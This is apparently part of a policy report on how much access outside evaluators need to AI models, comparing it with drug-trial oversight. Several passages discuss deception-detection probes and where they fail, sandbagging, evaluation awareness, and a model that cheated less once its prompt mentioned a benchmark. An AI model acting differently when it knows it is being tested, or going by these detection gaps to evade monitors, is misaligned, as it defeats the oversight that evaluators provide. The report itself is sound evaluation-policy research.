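The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no layers, and 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts, so access to one layer slightly more than made up for having a thirtieth of the data. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

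Results for individual models differed widely from these averages. Probes using only the reply text reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where they kept improving at deeper layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore grant too little access to another.

The same probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most training data, AUROC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On lies where the model chose a different answer under pressure, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and for some kinds so did more access. Goyal and colleagues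 suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

An evaluator who wants an upper limit on deception needs recall, not AUROC. The two are related only if one knows how the suspicion scores are distributed. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator sets the threshold so that a share *f* of honest replies causes false alarms, then

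recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − *f*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below applies this formula with *f* at 1%. These are illustrations, not measurements by Goyal and colleagues.

| What the probe had | AUROC | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no layers | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one layer | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one layer | 0.98 | 72% |
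| 3,000 transcripts, all layers tested, new kinds of lies | 0.67 | 4% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the probe would miss about 70% of lies at this threshold. If an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and dismisses every flag as a false alarm, the results support an upper limit on the rate of lying of about 0.4% if the probe detects 72% of lies, and about 7% if it detects 4%.

The study also covered two simpler tasks on small classifiers. One was measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups, and there more queries and larger probes helped far more than access to the classifier's internals. Access mattered most in the other task, detecting whether a developer had secretly reported the response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

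### Can activations replace a withheld trace?

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to reasoning traces. Their scale goes straight from the reply to probabilities and layers, so evaluators can't use it to judge how much activation access would make up for a missing trace. Researchers could find out by repeating the study on open-weight reasoning models, with the trace as another level of access.

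Until someone does, activations are a poor replacement for the trace in tests of deception or sandbagging. The evaluator needs known lies to train a probe, and without traces it is harder to tell which falsehoods were lies, so the probe may fail on the kind of deception that matters. A verbaliser doesn't need examples of lies in the same way, but the evaluator has to check its output, and the trace is one of the few things to check it against. An evaluator offered activations without traces should accept the activations, but should also ask for a sample of raw traces to measure what the activation methods miss.

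Evaluators need different access when the model writes no trace, or one too short to be informative. Activations are then the only direct record of the model's reasoning. For claims that a model lacks an ability, however, fine-tuning access replaces the trace better than activations do, because the evaluator can test whether fine-tuning raises the model's score without establishing why the score was low.

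### Apollo's proposed minimum

In May 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outside evaluators of loss-of-control risks should receive at least:

- raw traces;
- fine-tuning access;
- reduced-safeguard models;
- all relevant tools;
- intermediate activations.

If the developer steers its model against evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent facility.

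The minimum access list includes activations, but the argument behind it is that developers should provide them by default only where someone can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Apollo, which makes this argument, also tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present, so in practice the condition would nearly always be met. Including activations takes the minimum beyond the AL2 level that Charnock and colleagues judged feasible.

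Outside evaluation is Apollo's business, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its case for access to raw traces and fine-tuning is strong. The case for access to activations depends more on the evaluator. UK AISI's blue team had access to activations for 160 person-hours and still did worse than chance, so a developer could reasonably ask how an evaluator will validate its probes before granting this access. The same result wouldn't justify refusing fine-tuning, which was the most effective method in the game.

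Developers also worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. Narrower access would reduce the risk. The lie-detection results suggest that activations from a single layer may provide most of the benefit, but Mistral was an exception, so evaluators should be able to request activations from other layers.

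Developers could also train on the readings until the activations only look harmless, a risk that *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises about Anthropic's translations. As with traces, the agreement can restrict how the developer uses the readings.

### Access parity

Under access parity, outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo's version allows an exception if the developer can show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would work equally well. The EU's code of practice already includes traces and activations in its description of adequate access for in-house evaluators, so parity would extend that standard to outside evaluators.

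Under this rule, nobody has to predict which methods will matter next year, because outsiders become entitled to a new method when the developer starts using it. Developers also cannot reasonably object that a method is too immature to share when they already rely on it for their own safety claims. On Mythos Preview, for instance, an outside evaluator could have asked for both the verbaliser and the steering.

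However, parity alone gives outsiders only the access that the developer uses itself. A company that never examines activations would not have to share them, and one that wanted to keep a method private would have a reason to stop using it in safety tests. A fixed minimum addresses that weakness, which is a good reason to ask for both. The exception is also vague, because Apollo does not say who would judge whether an alternative is equivalent. If the developer decides, it could use the exception to avoid the requirement.

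By September, Apollo Research went further and called for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, to have access equivalent to an employee's. The pilot it announced with OpenAI in November has "scoped rules of access", though Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's arrangements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

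Instead of full parity, a developer may offer to run the sensitive experiments itself and return only the outputs. For steering, the evaluator would send test scenarios and receive the model's steered responses. This protects the internals, but the evaluator can't easily tell whether the developer applied the steering it described, or any at all. The manipulation results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that outputs alone may not reveal a substitution, though those results come from small classifiers. Before accepting the offer as equivalent to full parity, the evaluator should at least be able to choose the strength and direction of the steering, add control directions, and watch some of the runs as they happen.

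## How drug sponsors and contract research organisations divide duties and data

When a developer runs a sensitive experiment itself and returns only the results, the evaluator has to rely on records that someone else made. Drug regulators are in the same position with almost every medicine they approve. A drug company, called the sponsor, pays for trials of its own product and often hires a contract research organisation (CRO) to run all or part of them. The regulator watches very little of this work but must decide whether to believe the results.

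### A trial from protocol to submission

US federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, define a contract research organisation (CRO) as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the protocol (the written plan of the trial), monitoring the clinics or preparing documents for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Europe follows a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current version, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

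Suppose a company, the sponsor, wants to test an antibiotic at 50 clinics and hires a CRO. The protocol specifies what data the clinics will collect and how, and a separate plan usually covers the analysis. One of these documents should say in advance which patients the analysis may leave out. At each clinic, a doctor called the investigator treats the patients and keeps the source data, such as medical charts, signed consent forms and laboratory results. Clinic staff copy the relevant figures into a case report form for the sponsor. The CRO's monitors compare the forms with the charts, often for only a sample of patients. Once they have resolved the errors, the sponsor restricts editing of the data, statisticians learn who received which drug and run the planned analysis, and the sponsor submits its report to the regulator.

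| Record | Who makes and holds it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and analysis plan | Sponsor, or the CRO on its behalf | Regulator; clinics and ethics board see the protocol |
| Source data | Investigator at the clinic | CRO's monitors, sponsor's auditors, regulator |
| Case report forms | Investigator fills them in; sponsor or CRO usually runs the database | Monitors, auditors, regulator |
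| Analysis and final report | Sponsor or CRO | Regulator |

The CRO can therefore read the source data in such a trial, but the clinic keeps it. The ICH guideline adds that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that the trial's systems capture, because it could then change the data undetected. To change a figure that a doctor entered, the sponsor needs a justification, the doctor's advance agreement and a record of the change.

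### Who answers for the work

A US sponsor can transfer any or all of its obligations to a CRO, but it has to describe the transfer in writing. Under section 312.52 of the federal regulations, the sponsor keeps any obligation that the document doesn't cover. If a contract makes the CRO responsible for visiting clinics but doesn't mention reporting side effects to the FDA, the sponsor still has to report them. A CRO that fails to meet an obligation it accepted faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would. The sponsor also has to tell the FDA which CRO it hired and which obligations it transferred, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

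The default rule matters because contracts are often vague. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the FDA, said sponsors run into problems when there is "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations".

The ICH guideline has a similar default but goes further by holding sponsors ultimately responsible for patients' safety and the reliability of the data, even when they have transferred every activity. The sponsor should also oversee the CRO's important work, including anything the CRO subcontracts.

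### Direct access, inspection and monitoring committees

The sponsor must arrange access to the source data before the trial begins. Under the ICH guideline, its agreements with clinics and CROs should give monitors, auditors and regulators "direct access", which means permission to examine, analyse and verify the records, on site or remotely. Patients consent to this access when they join the trial. Anyone with direct access must take reasonable precautions to protect patients' identities and the sponsor's proprietary information, so inspectors can see the records even when they contain commercial secrets.

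In the United States, the FDA can see, copy and verify any record or report relating to a trial under these rules. If a clinic doesn't make its records available, the sponsor has to stop sending it the drug. Sponsors and investigators generally keep their records until two years after the FDA approves the drug, or two years after the work stops if the FDA doesn't approve it. Investigators can usually withhold patients' names unless the inspector needs to study particular cases more closely or has reason to believe the records don't describe real patients or real results.

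The ICH guideline advises regulators not to routinely request a sponsor's own audit reports, so that internal auditors can write frankly. Regulators can still ask for a report if they suspect serious violations.

Some trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, which periodically reviews safety data and interim results and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The committee often sees the results for each treatment group while the sponsor's trial team does not, so it can notice harm without letting the team adjust the trial to suit the results. Members should have relevant expertise, and their conflicts of interest should be managed. The committee should follow written procedures and record its decisions. But the sponsor generally decides whether to set up a committee and whether to follow its advice. The committee relies on data from others, so it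 offers little protection against a clinic that invents patients.

### The Ketek safety study

In 2001, the drug company Aventis began a safety study of its antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek. The study enrolled more than 24,000 patients, and Aventis hired a CRO, PPD, to monitor the clinics. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007), Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in rural Alabama who had never worked on an FDA-regulated study, enrolled 407 patients in about three months.

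In February 2002, PPD's monitors told Aventis that the laboratory results looked "so uniform as to potentially be the same sample". They also noticed that the doctor had enrolled 10 to 15 or more patients seconds to a minute apart on many days. One patient's signature on a consent form didn't match the one in the medical chart, and seemed to be in the study coordinator's handwriting. PPD later found that the clinic had reported no side effects for the first 360 patients.

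Aventis asked a statistician to calculate how likely the matching laboratory results were to arise by chance. The statistician couldn't decide what should count as "similar" and instead compared the Alabama clinic with the two next-largest sites. One of those sites had the same unusual uniformity, so the statistician concluded that a systematic pattern in Alabama was unlikely. The FDA objected that the other site might have had the same problem. An evaluator who judges a suspicious model by comparing it with an older one could make the same mistake.

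The monitoring plan called for checks on 25% of patients, but by March 2002 PPD and Aventis had compared reports with source data for only 49 of the 407 patients, or 12%. Kirkman Campbell later pleaded guilty to mail fraud in connection with one fictitious patient. If the 49 were a random sample, the chance that they included that patient was 12%. Even then, the check might have found nothing wrong, because Kirkman Campbell had falsified documents to support the patient's existence, and the patient's chart could have matched the report. The best clues were details outside the medical data, such as enrolment times and handwriting.

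Aventis submitted the study to the FDA in July 2002. A routine FDA inspection that October raised concerns about invented patients and data, and Kirkman Campbell eventually received a 57-month prison sentence. The FDA inspected eight of the study's sites and considered the data from four of them unreliable.

Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), said that Aventis, PPD and the study's ethics board all had direct knowledge of serious misconduct, yet none notified the FDA. By his account, a PPD monitor phoned the ethics board and asked it to protect the patients, and the board did nothing. Prosecutors declined to charge Aventis. They thought a conviction was highly unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved Ketek anyway.

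In *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, Senator Charles Grassley's office also criticised the FDA for citing the study as evidence of the drug's safety despite an internal FDA memo of March 2004. The memo concluded that the integrity of data from all the study's sites "cannot be assured with any degree of confidence".

### Synapse Labs and the suspended medicines

Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, ran bioequivalence studies, which check that a generic delivers as much of the active ingredient into the body as the brand-name product. The CRO generates the data in these studies, so it has more control over the evidence than PPD had. According to EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023), Spanish inspectors visited Synapse in November 2020 and November 2022, and their findings cast serious doubt on its clinical and laboratory data.

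EMA then reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for companies in the EU. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023), about 35 had enough other evidence to stay on the market or continue towards approval. The agency recommended suspending or refusing authorisation for the rest. It exempted one more medicine after a re-examination, and the European Commission made the decision binding in May 2024. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) reports no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness, and says countries could postpone suspending critical medicines for up to two years.

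The FDA detected the problem by analysing data that drug companies had submitted. In a June 2024 letter to Synapse, the FDA described people whose blood concentrations rose and fell in nearly identical patterns, which is very unlikely given the normal differences between people. In another study, Synapse had replaced valid measurements with new ones, and the study would have failed with the originals.

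Synapse defended one set of matching profiles with figures that had each person's baseline iron level subtracted. The FDA replied that raw data are better for finding anomalies, because the subtraction can exaggerate differences. For example, if two people's readings are 107 and 102 and their baselines are 100 and 101, the readings differ by about 5%, but the corrected figures, 7 and 1, differ by 600%. In Synapse's data, one difference shrank from 600% to 18% when the FDA used the uncorrected measurements, and another shrank from 400% to 0.4%. A summary of a reasoning trace could also hide an anomaly that is obvious in the raw trace, even if nobody intended it to.

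Synapse pointed out that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it without detecting the falsified data, and that sponsors and independent monitors had audited it and reported no critical problems. The FDA didn't accept this as a defence, but it suggests that a clean inspection is only limited evidence that data are reliable.

The FDA rejected all data from Synapse's studies. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), it told sponsors to repeat the essential studies elsewhere. Affected generics stayed on the US market, but the FDA stopped recommending them as automatic substitutes for the brand-name drugs.

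Besides Synapse, the FDA lists notices about data from Cetero in 2011, Semler in 2016, and Panexcell and Synchron in 2021. RAPS's *FDA uncovers significant data integrity concerns* describes a later case in which the FDA required companies to repeat studies that the CRO Raptim had run. The FDA's list contains only problems that someone caught, so it can't show how often CRO data are unreliable.

### The arrangement mapped onto AI evaluation

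| In a drug trial | Nearest counterpart in AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | The developer often also runs the computers on which the test takes place |
| CRO | Outside evaluator | A CRO carries out the sponsor's duties, while an evaluator tests the developer's claims |
| Investigator at a clinic | Whoever runs the tests | A clinic keeps its own charts, while the developer keeps a withheld trace |
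| Protocol and analysis plan | Written safety claim, test set-up and threshold | Evaluators often change their methods as they learn |
| Source data | Raw traces, outputs, action logs and run settings | The model under test writes the trace |
| Case report form | Trace summary or score sheet | The evaluator may have no original to compare it with |
| Audit trail | Log of model versions, settings and changes to records | The developer usually controls the log |
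| Data monitoring committee | Outside group that reviews results during testing and can recommend a pause | Developers have no standard practice of using one |
| Regulator's inspection | Government access to the developer's records | It depends on local law, and may otherwise be only what a contract allows |

Several drug-trial rules would work in AI evaluation with little change. The most useful is probably the default in section 312.52. An evaluation agreement could state that any check the evaluator doesn't accept in writing remains the developer's job. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements about the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and an agreement that listed that check as OpenAI's would make clear that METR had not done it.

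The rule on patients' names also suggests a compromise for traces that contain personal data or trade secrets. The developer could black out those passages at first, but would have to reveal them if the evaluator had reason to doubt a record or needed to study a case more closely.

A data monitoring committee would be most useful in a long evaluation, or while a company is using a new model internally. A few outsiders could read raw traces as they accumulate, without passing them to the rest of the evaluation team, and recommend a pause if they saw sabotage. They would need a way to check that they were receiving all the traces, since they could give false reassurance if they saw only selected runs.

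### Does an AI evaluator have more independence but less access?

On one reading of the comparison, a CRO sees the source data but is not independent, so its credibility depends on preserved records and a regulator who can inspect them. An AI evaluator may be more independent than a CRO but see less.

In the Ketek case, PPD, the CRO, read the charts and raised the right concerns, but mainly with the sponsor, and the study went to the FDA anyway. A CRO is legally a contractor, but that doesn't make it free to act against the sponsor's wishes. The FDA could uncover the fraud because the clinic's records still existed and FDA inspectors had a right to read them.

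The right to inspect was not enough to expose the falsification at Synapse. Regulators had inspected the company and, by its own account, missed it. The FDA also needed detailed measurements in a form it could analyse and the statistical skill to recognise impossible patterns. A government inspector who can visit an AI developer but has no tools for searching millions of traces might do no better than the early inspectors did at Synapse.

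The second part of the reading is true of only some AI evaluators. METR has read raw traces from several OpenAI models, and Apollo Research's embedded staff at OpenAI may see far more than a conventional evaluator. Like a PPD monitor, an embedded evaluator can see the records well and works closely with the company. Such an evaluator needs the right to take serious findings to a regulator. By Stupak's account, the PPD monitor's call to the ethics board achieved nothing, and PPD never notified the FDA. Evaluators also vary in independence, because some accept payment from developers and nearly all depend on them for access.

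The two fields differ more consistently in who controls the source data. A sponsor that runs a multi-clinic trial can't quietly rewrite the charts, because they belong to the clinics. A developer that withholds traces has sole control of them, and the ICH guideline is meant to prevent sponsors from having that kind of control over trial data. Synapse is an example of the danger of letting one organisation produce the evidence and keep the records. Using an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer doesn't remove this danger if the only copy of the evidence is on the developer's servers.

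An evaluator could reduce that control by keeping the encrypted copies of the traces, even without reading them all. The developer could then no longer delete a trace and deny that it existed. Keeping copies would protect against altered traces only if the evaluator could also confirm that the decrypted text matched the original.

### Where the comparison fails

A trial's main analysis follows a plan the sponsor fixed in advance, and the trial report has to disclose any departures from the plan made after the statisticians learned who received which drug. AI evaluators need more freedom, since an attack on a safeguard works partly because the attacker adapts to each refusal. An evaluator can still fix the number of runs, the scoring rule and the threshold for the main claim in advance, and label everything else exploratory.

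A more serious difference is that a model may adapt to the test. Patients' expectations can also affect how they feel during a trial, although guessing the study's purpose cannot lower a drug's concentration in their blood. Trials deal with expectations by giving a comparison group a placebo or another drug and hiding who received which, so that expectations affect both groups about equally. An evaluator has no similar comparison for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less once its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

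In the Ketek study, a person running the trial committed the fraud, whereas in an AI evaluation the model being tested may itself produce misleading evidence. Even if a developer preserves every trace and gives inspectors full access, the traces might omit the real reason for an action. Inspection can establish that a trace is authentic, but evaluators need other methods, such as fine-tuning the model or examining its activations, to find out what the trace leaves out.

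The FDA could also recognise Synapse's data as false because researchers know a lot about how human bodies vary. Evaluators know much less about what a new model's traces should look like, so if a developer removed a sentence from 1 trace in 100, the remaining text might contain no statistical sign of the change.

AI evaluations are much easier to repeat than drug studies. After the Synapse findings, companies had to recruit new volunteers, and EMA gave makers of critical medicines a year to supply new data. An evaluator could rerun 1,000 prompts in hours if the developer had kept the exact version of the model. US rules already require sponsors of certain bioequivalence studies to keep reserve samples of the product they tested and release them to the FDA on request. A developer could similarly keep the tested model, along with its system prompt and settings, for as long as anyone relies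 on the evaluation. A second run would produce new traces, so the developer would also have to keep the original traces for anyone who later needed to check the first run.

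## What happened when outsiders gained access to drug-trial data

Drug regulators see trial records that doctors and independent researchers usually don't. In a few cases, outsiders have obtained those records and compared them with what the sponsor or its academic partners had published. Both analyses cover the same trial, so any difference in their conclusions comes from what the outsiders could see or how they analysed the data.

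### Antidepressants in journals and in the FDA's files

Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support a drug's approval, and specify in advance how they will analyse it. Afterwards, they send the FDA the results and the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) used the FDA's reviews of this material to check what journals had published about 12 antidepressants. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

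| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive despite the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 articles, 48 (94%) reported positive results, but the FDA considered only 51% of the trials positive. Nine of the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's assessment left out the result for the trial's original main outcome.

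The journals also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured this with an effect size called Hedges's *g*:

*g* = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / pooled standard deviation.

The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, it was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the gap came from trials that never reached a journal, and 0.04 from how the articles reported the rest. Complete records of the published trials would have corrected only the 0.04. An evaluator who receives raw traces only from runs that the developer picked has the same problem, and also needs a list of all the runs.

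The benefit was smaller in the FDA's data, but each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo. Turner and colleagues probably counted a few published trials as unpublished, because they excluded articles that covered several trials. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals transparently reported 47% of negative trials of newer antidepressants, up from 11% for older ones. For antipsychotics, *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished, but the effect size in journals was only slightly larger than in the FDA's data, and the difference could have been due to chance.

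### The oseltamivir study reports

After a trial, the sponsor writes a clinical study report for regulators, which describes the methods and results in far more detail than a journal article. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, checked both kinds of document for 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as the main outcome and the side effects. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 46% for journal articles.

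Study reports were long confidential. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) describe trying and failing to get them from Roche, the maker of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). They were working on a review for Cochrane, a network of researchers that assesses medical evidence. According to a news story in The BMJ (2014), the reviewers and the journal spent four and a half years obtaining full data on oseltamivir and on zanamivir, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

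The companies had cited data protection, but they eventually sent 11 CDs holding more than 160,000 pages. "They just couriered them over to me," Carl Heneghan, one of the reviewers, told The BMJ (2014).

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) analysed 46 trials with more than 24,000 participants. In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time until symptoms eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated. According to The BMJ, the review concluded that England's health department had wasted more than £500 million stockpiling neuraminidase inhibitors.

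Even with the full reports, reviewers couldn't establish whether oseltamivir prevents pneumonia. Patients who took it reported about one fewer case for every 100 people treated. But no trial had defined pneumonia, and the five trials with a fuller diagnostic form showed no significant reduction. The companies could share only what the trials had measured. Access to raw traces has the same limit when a model doesn't write its reasoning down.

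Researchers still disagreed about oseltamivir after outsiders gained full access to the trial data. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that they generally agree the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day, but still disagree about how it works. The same article recommends stockpiling the drug because observational studies suggest that it prevents deaths among severely ill patients. The trials contain too little evidence on severe outcomes to test this.

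### Study 329

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, randomly assigned 275 patients to paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or placebo. A 2001 journal article by Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for these patients.

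On effectiveness, the reanalysis matched the figures in the company's study report. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and under the trial's protocol only a difference of at least 4 points would matter clinically. The 2001 article relied on four outcomes that appeared in no version of the protocol. According to the study report, these came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it. They needed the protocol and the study report to overturn the claim of effectiveness, but not individual patients' records.

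The company had listed each patient's side effects in an appendix to the study report, with the recording doctor's words next to a standard term from the company's own dictionary. The dictionary's term for suicidal behaviour was "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' words using MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators now use.

| Source | Side effects on paroxetine (93 patients) | Side effects on placebo (87 patients) | Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, paroxetine | Same, placebo |
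|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 (one only possible) |

The increase from 265 to 481 side effects on paroxetine exaggerates the change, because the count on placebo also rose. Per patient, side effects were 1.2 times as common on paroxetine as on placebo in the article, and 1.4 times as common in the reanalysis. The grouping of side effects made a larger difference. The article had grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which are also common on placebo. Le Noury and colleagues counted psychiatric events separately and found 103 on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

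### A thousand hours at a remote screen

To check the appendix, Le Noury and colleagues asked for the clinics' case report forms. GSK provided about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time. The team couldn't print pages, write notes in the margins or put together packets for several people to code independently. *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, a letter about the same system, adds that users had to enter several passwords repeatedly and couldn't use their own software.

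In practice, only one person could do the work, with a second for unclear cases. Reading the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, took about 1,000 hours, or about 11 hours per patient. At least 1,000 pages were missing. One form contained a sheet marking pages 114 to 223 as absent, with no reason given.

The 93 forms contained 493 side effects, but the appendix listed only 443, so the company had failed to copy about 10% of them. The omissions were nearly as common for placebo (13%) as for paroxetine (14%) and barely affected the overall comparison, though about half of the missing paroxetine events were psychiatric. The 10% figure can't be applied to the other 182 patients, because the team had deliberately chosen people who dropped out or became suicidal.

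The team reclassified side effects mostly from the appendix, which was already on GSK's website, although *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* credits the case report forms with making the reclassification possible. The forms added 23 events on paroxetine to the 481 already counted. They mattered more as a check on the appendix, which nobody could have trusted without them.

The team was not neutral. One member had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. They tried to limit their bias by following the company's original protocol, coding the events before adding the names of the drugs, and publishing their data. However, the protocol had not specified a coding dictionary, and the team acknowledged that other reasonable choices would give different counts of suicidal behaviour. Their finding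 on effectiveness is therefore more reliable than their exact figures for harm. GSK maintained that the 2001 article was not false or misleading.

The reanalysis did little to change the published record. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and three weeks after a lawsuit sought the article's retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports that a judge has since dismissed the suit.

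### Reanalyses that confirmed the original

Researchers chose Study 329 because they already distrusted it. Doshi (2013) had named it among trials whose published reports contained inaccuracies. This case therefore can't show how often a typical trial would fail such a check.

*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018) took a less selective approach, trying to repeat the main results of 37 trials from The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which both required authors to share data. The researchers could get adequate data for only 17 trials and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two others contained errors but supported similar conclusions, and one article didn't describe its methods well enough for anyone to repeat the analysis.

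That is reassuring about the 17 trials, but the other 20 could have been just as sound or much worse, since authors whose results hold up may be more willing to share their data. Most of these reanalyses also started from data that the authors supplied, so they would have caught a miscalculation but not an invented patient. An evaluator who recomputes a developer's scores from its spreadsheet can likewise catch errors in the calculation but not false entries in the spreadsheet.

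### What journals and regulators require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets standards for leading medical journals, tells authors to avoid agreements that limit their access to a study's data or their freedom to publish. Since 2018, it has also required reports of trials to state whether the authors will share data, though they may say they won't. *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* (Naudet et al.) argues that stating a plan doesn't ensure that anyone shares data, and calls for a stronger rule with strict enforcement.

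EMA went further with Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015. The agency publishes the clinical study reports that companies submit for approval, after removing personal details and a limited amount of commercially confidential information. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and researchers who identify themselves can download them. EMA suspended most publication in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. The first phase of the policy covers reports, not patients' individual records. For a trial like Study 329, the reports would be enough for outsiders to challenge the claim of effectiveness, but they would still have to ask the company for the case report forms.

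In July 2005, JAMA, a leading US medical journal, began requiring an independent academic statistician to analyse the data from any company-funded trial before it would publish the results. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) compared the three years before the rule with the three years after. The number of industry-funded trials fell in JAMA but rose in two rival journals, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. The obvious explanation is that companies took their trials elsewhere, but JAMA's editors may also have rejected more of them. The study can't rule this out because it counted published articles, not submissions.

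JAMA dropped the rule in 2013. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* reports that JAMA had found the extra analyses made no significant difference to results. That is weak evidence that the rule was useless. The independent statisticians would also have found little to correct if the rule had led companies with doubtful analyses to avoid JAMA or take more care. JAMA still requires at least one author without ties to the funder to have access to the data and take responsibility for the analysis.

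AI developers can also avoid a strict evaluator by choosing a more lenient one, so an evaluator that insists on raw traces may lose work to others. A common minimum for access across evaluators would prevent this.

### Sponsors' rights over data and publication

An article with an academic author may not be independent. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* describes an earlier study in which Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish authorities approved in 2004, and found constraints on publication in 41 of them. The paper found a similar pattern in its own more recent sample, where none of the trials told patients about these constraints.

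*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) studied a larger set of protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. In 393 of 456 (86%), the company had the right to review or disapprove the manuscript. The 86% overstates how often companies could block a paper, because it includes companies that could only review the manuscript, to correct mistakes or object to the release of secrets. Companies with the right to disapprove it may have been able to stop publication. Protocols also record only what companies were entitled to do, and companies may rarely have used these rights.

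Sponsors often control the analysis too. Rasmussen and colleagues reported in 2018 that funders took part in the data analysis in 146 of 200 industry-funded trials in leading journals, while academic authors took part in 79. An academic who writes the article without analysing the data depends on the company's tables, much as an evaluator without traces depends on the developer's account of them. Contracts for AI evaluations raise the same questions about who may publish and when.

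### Applying this to withheld traces

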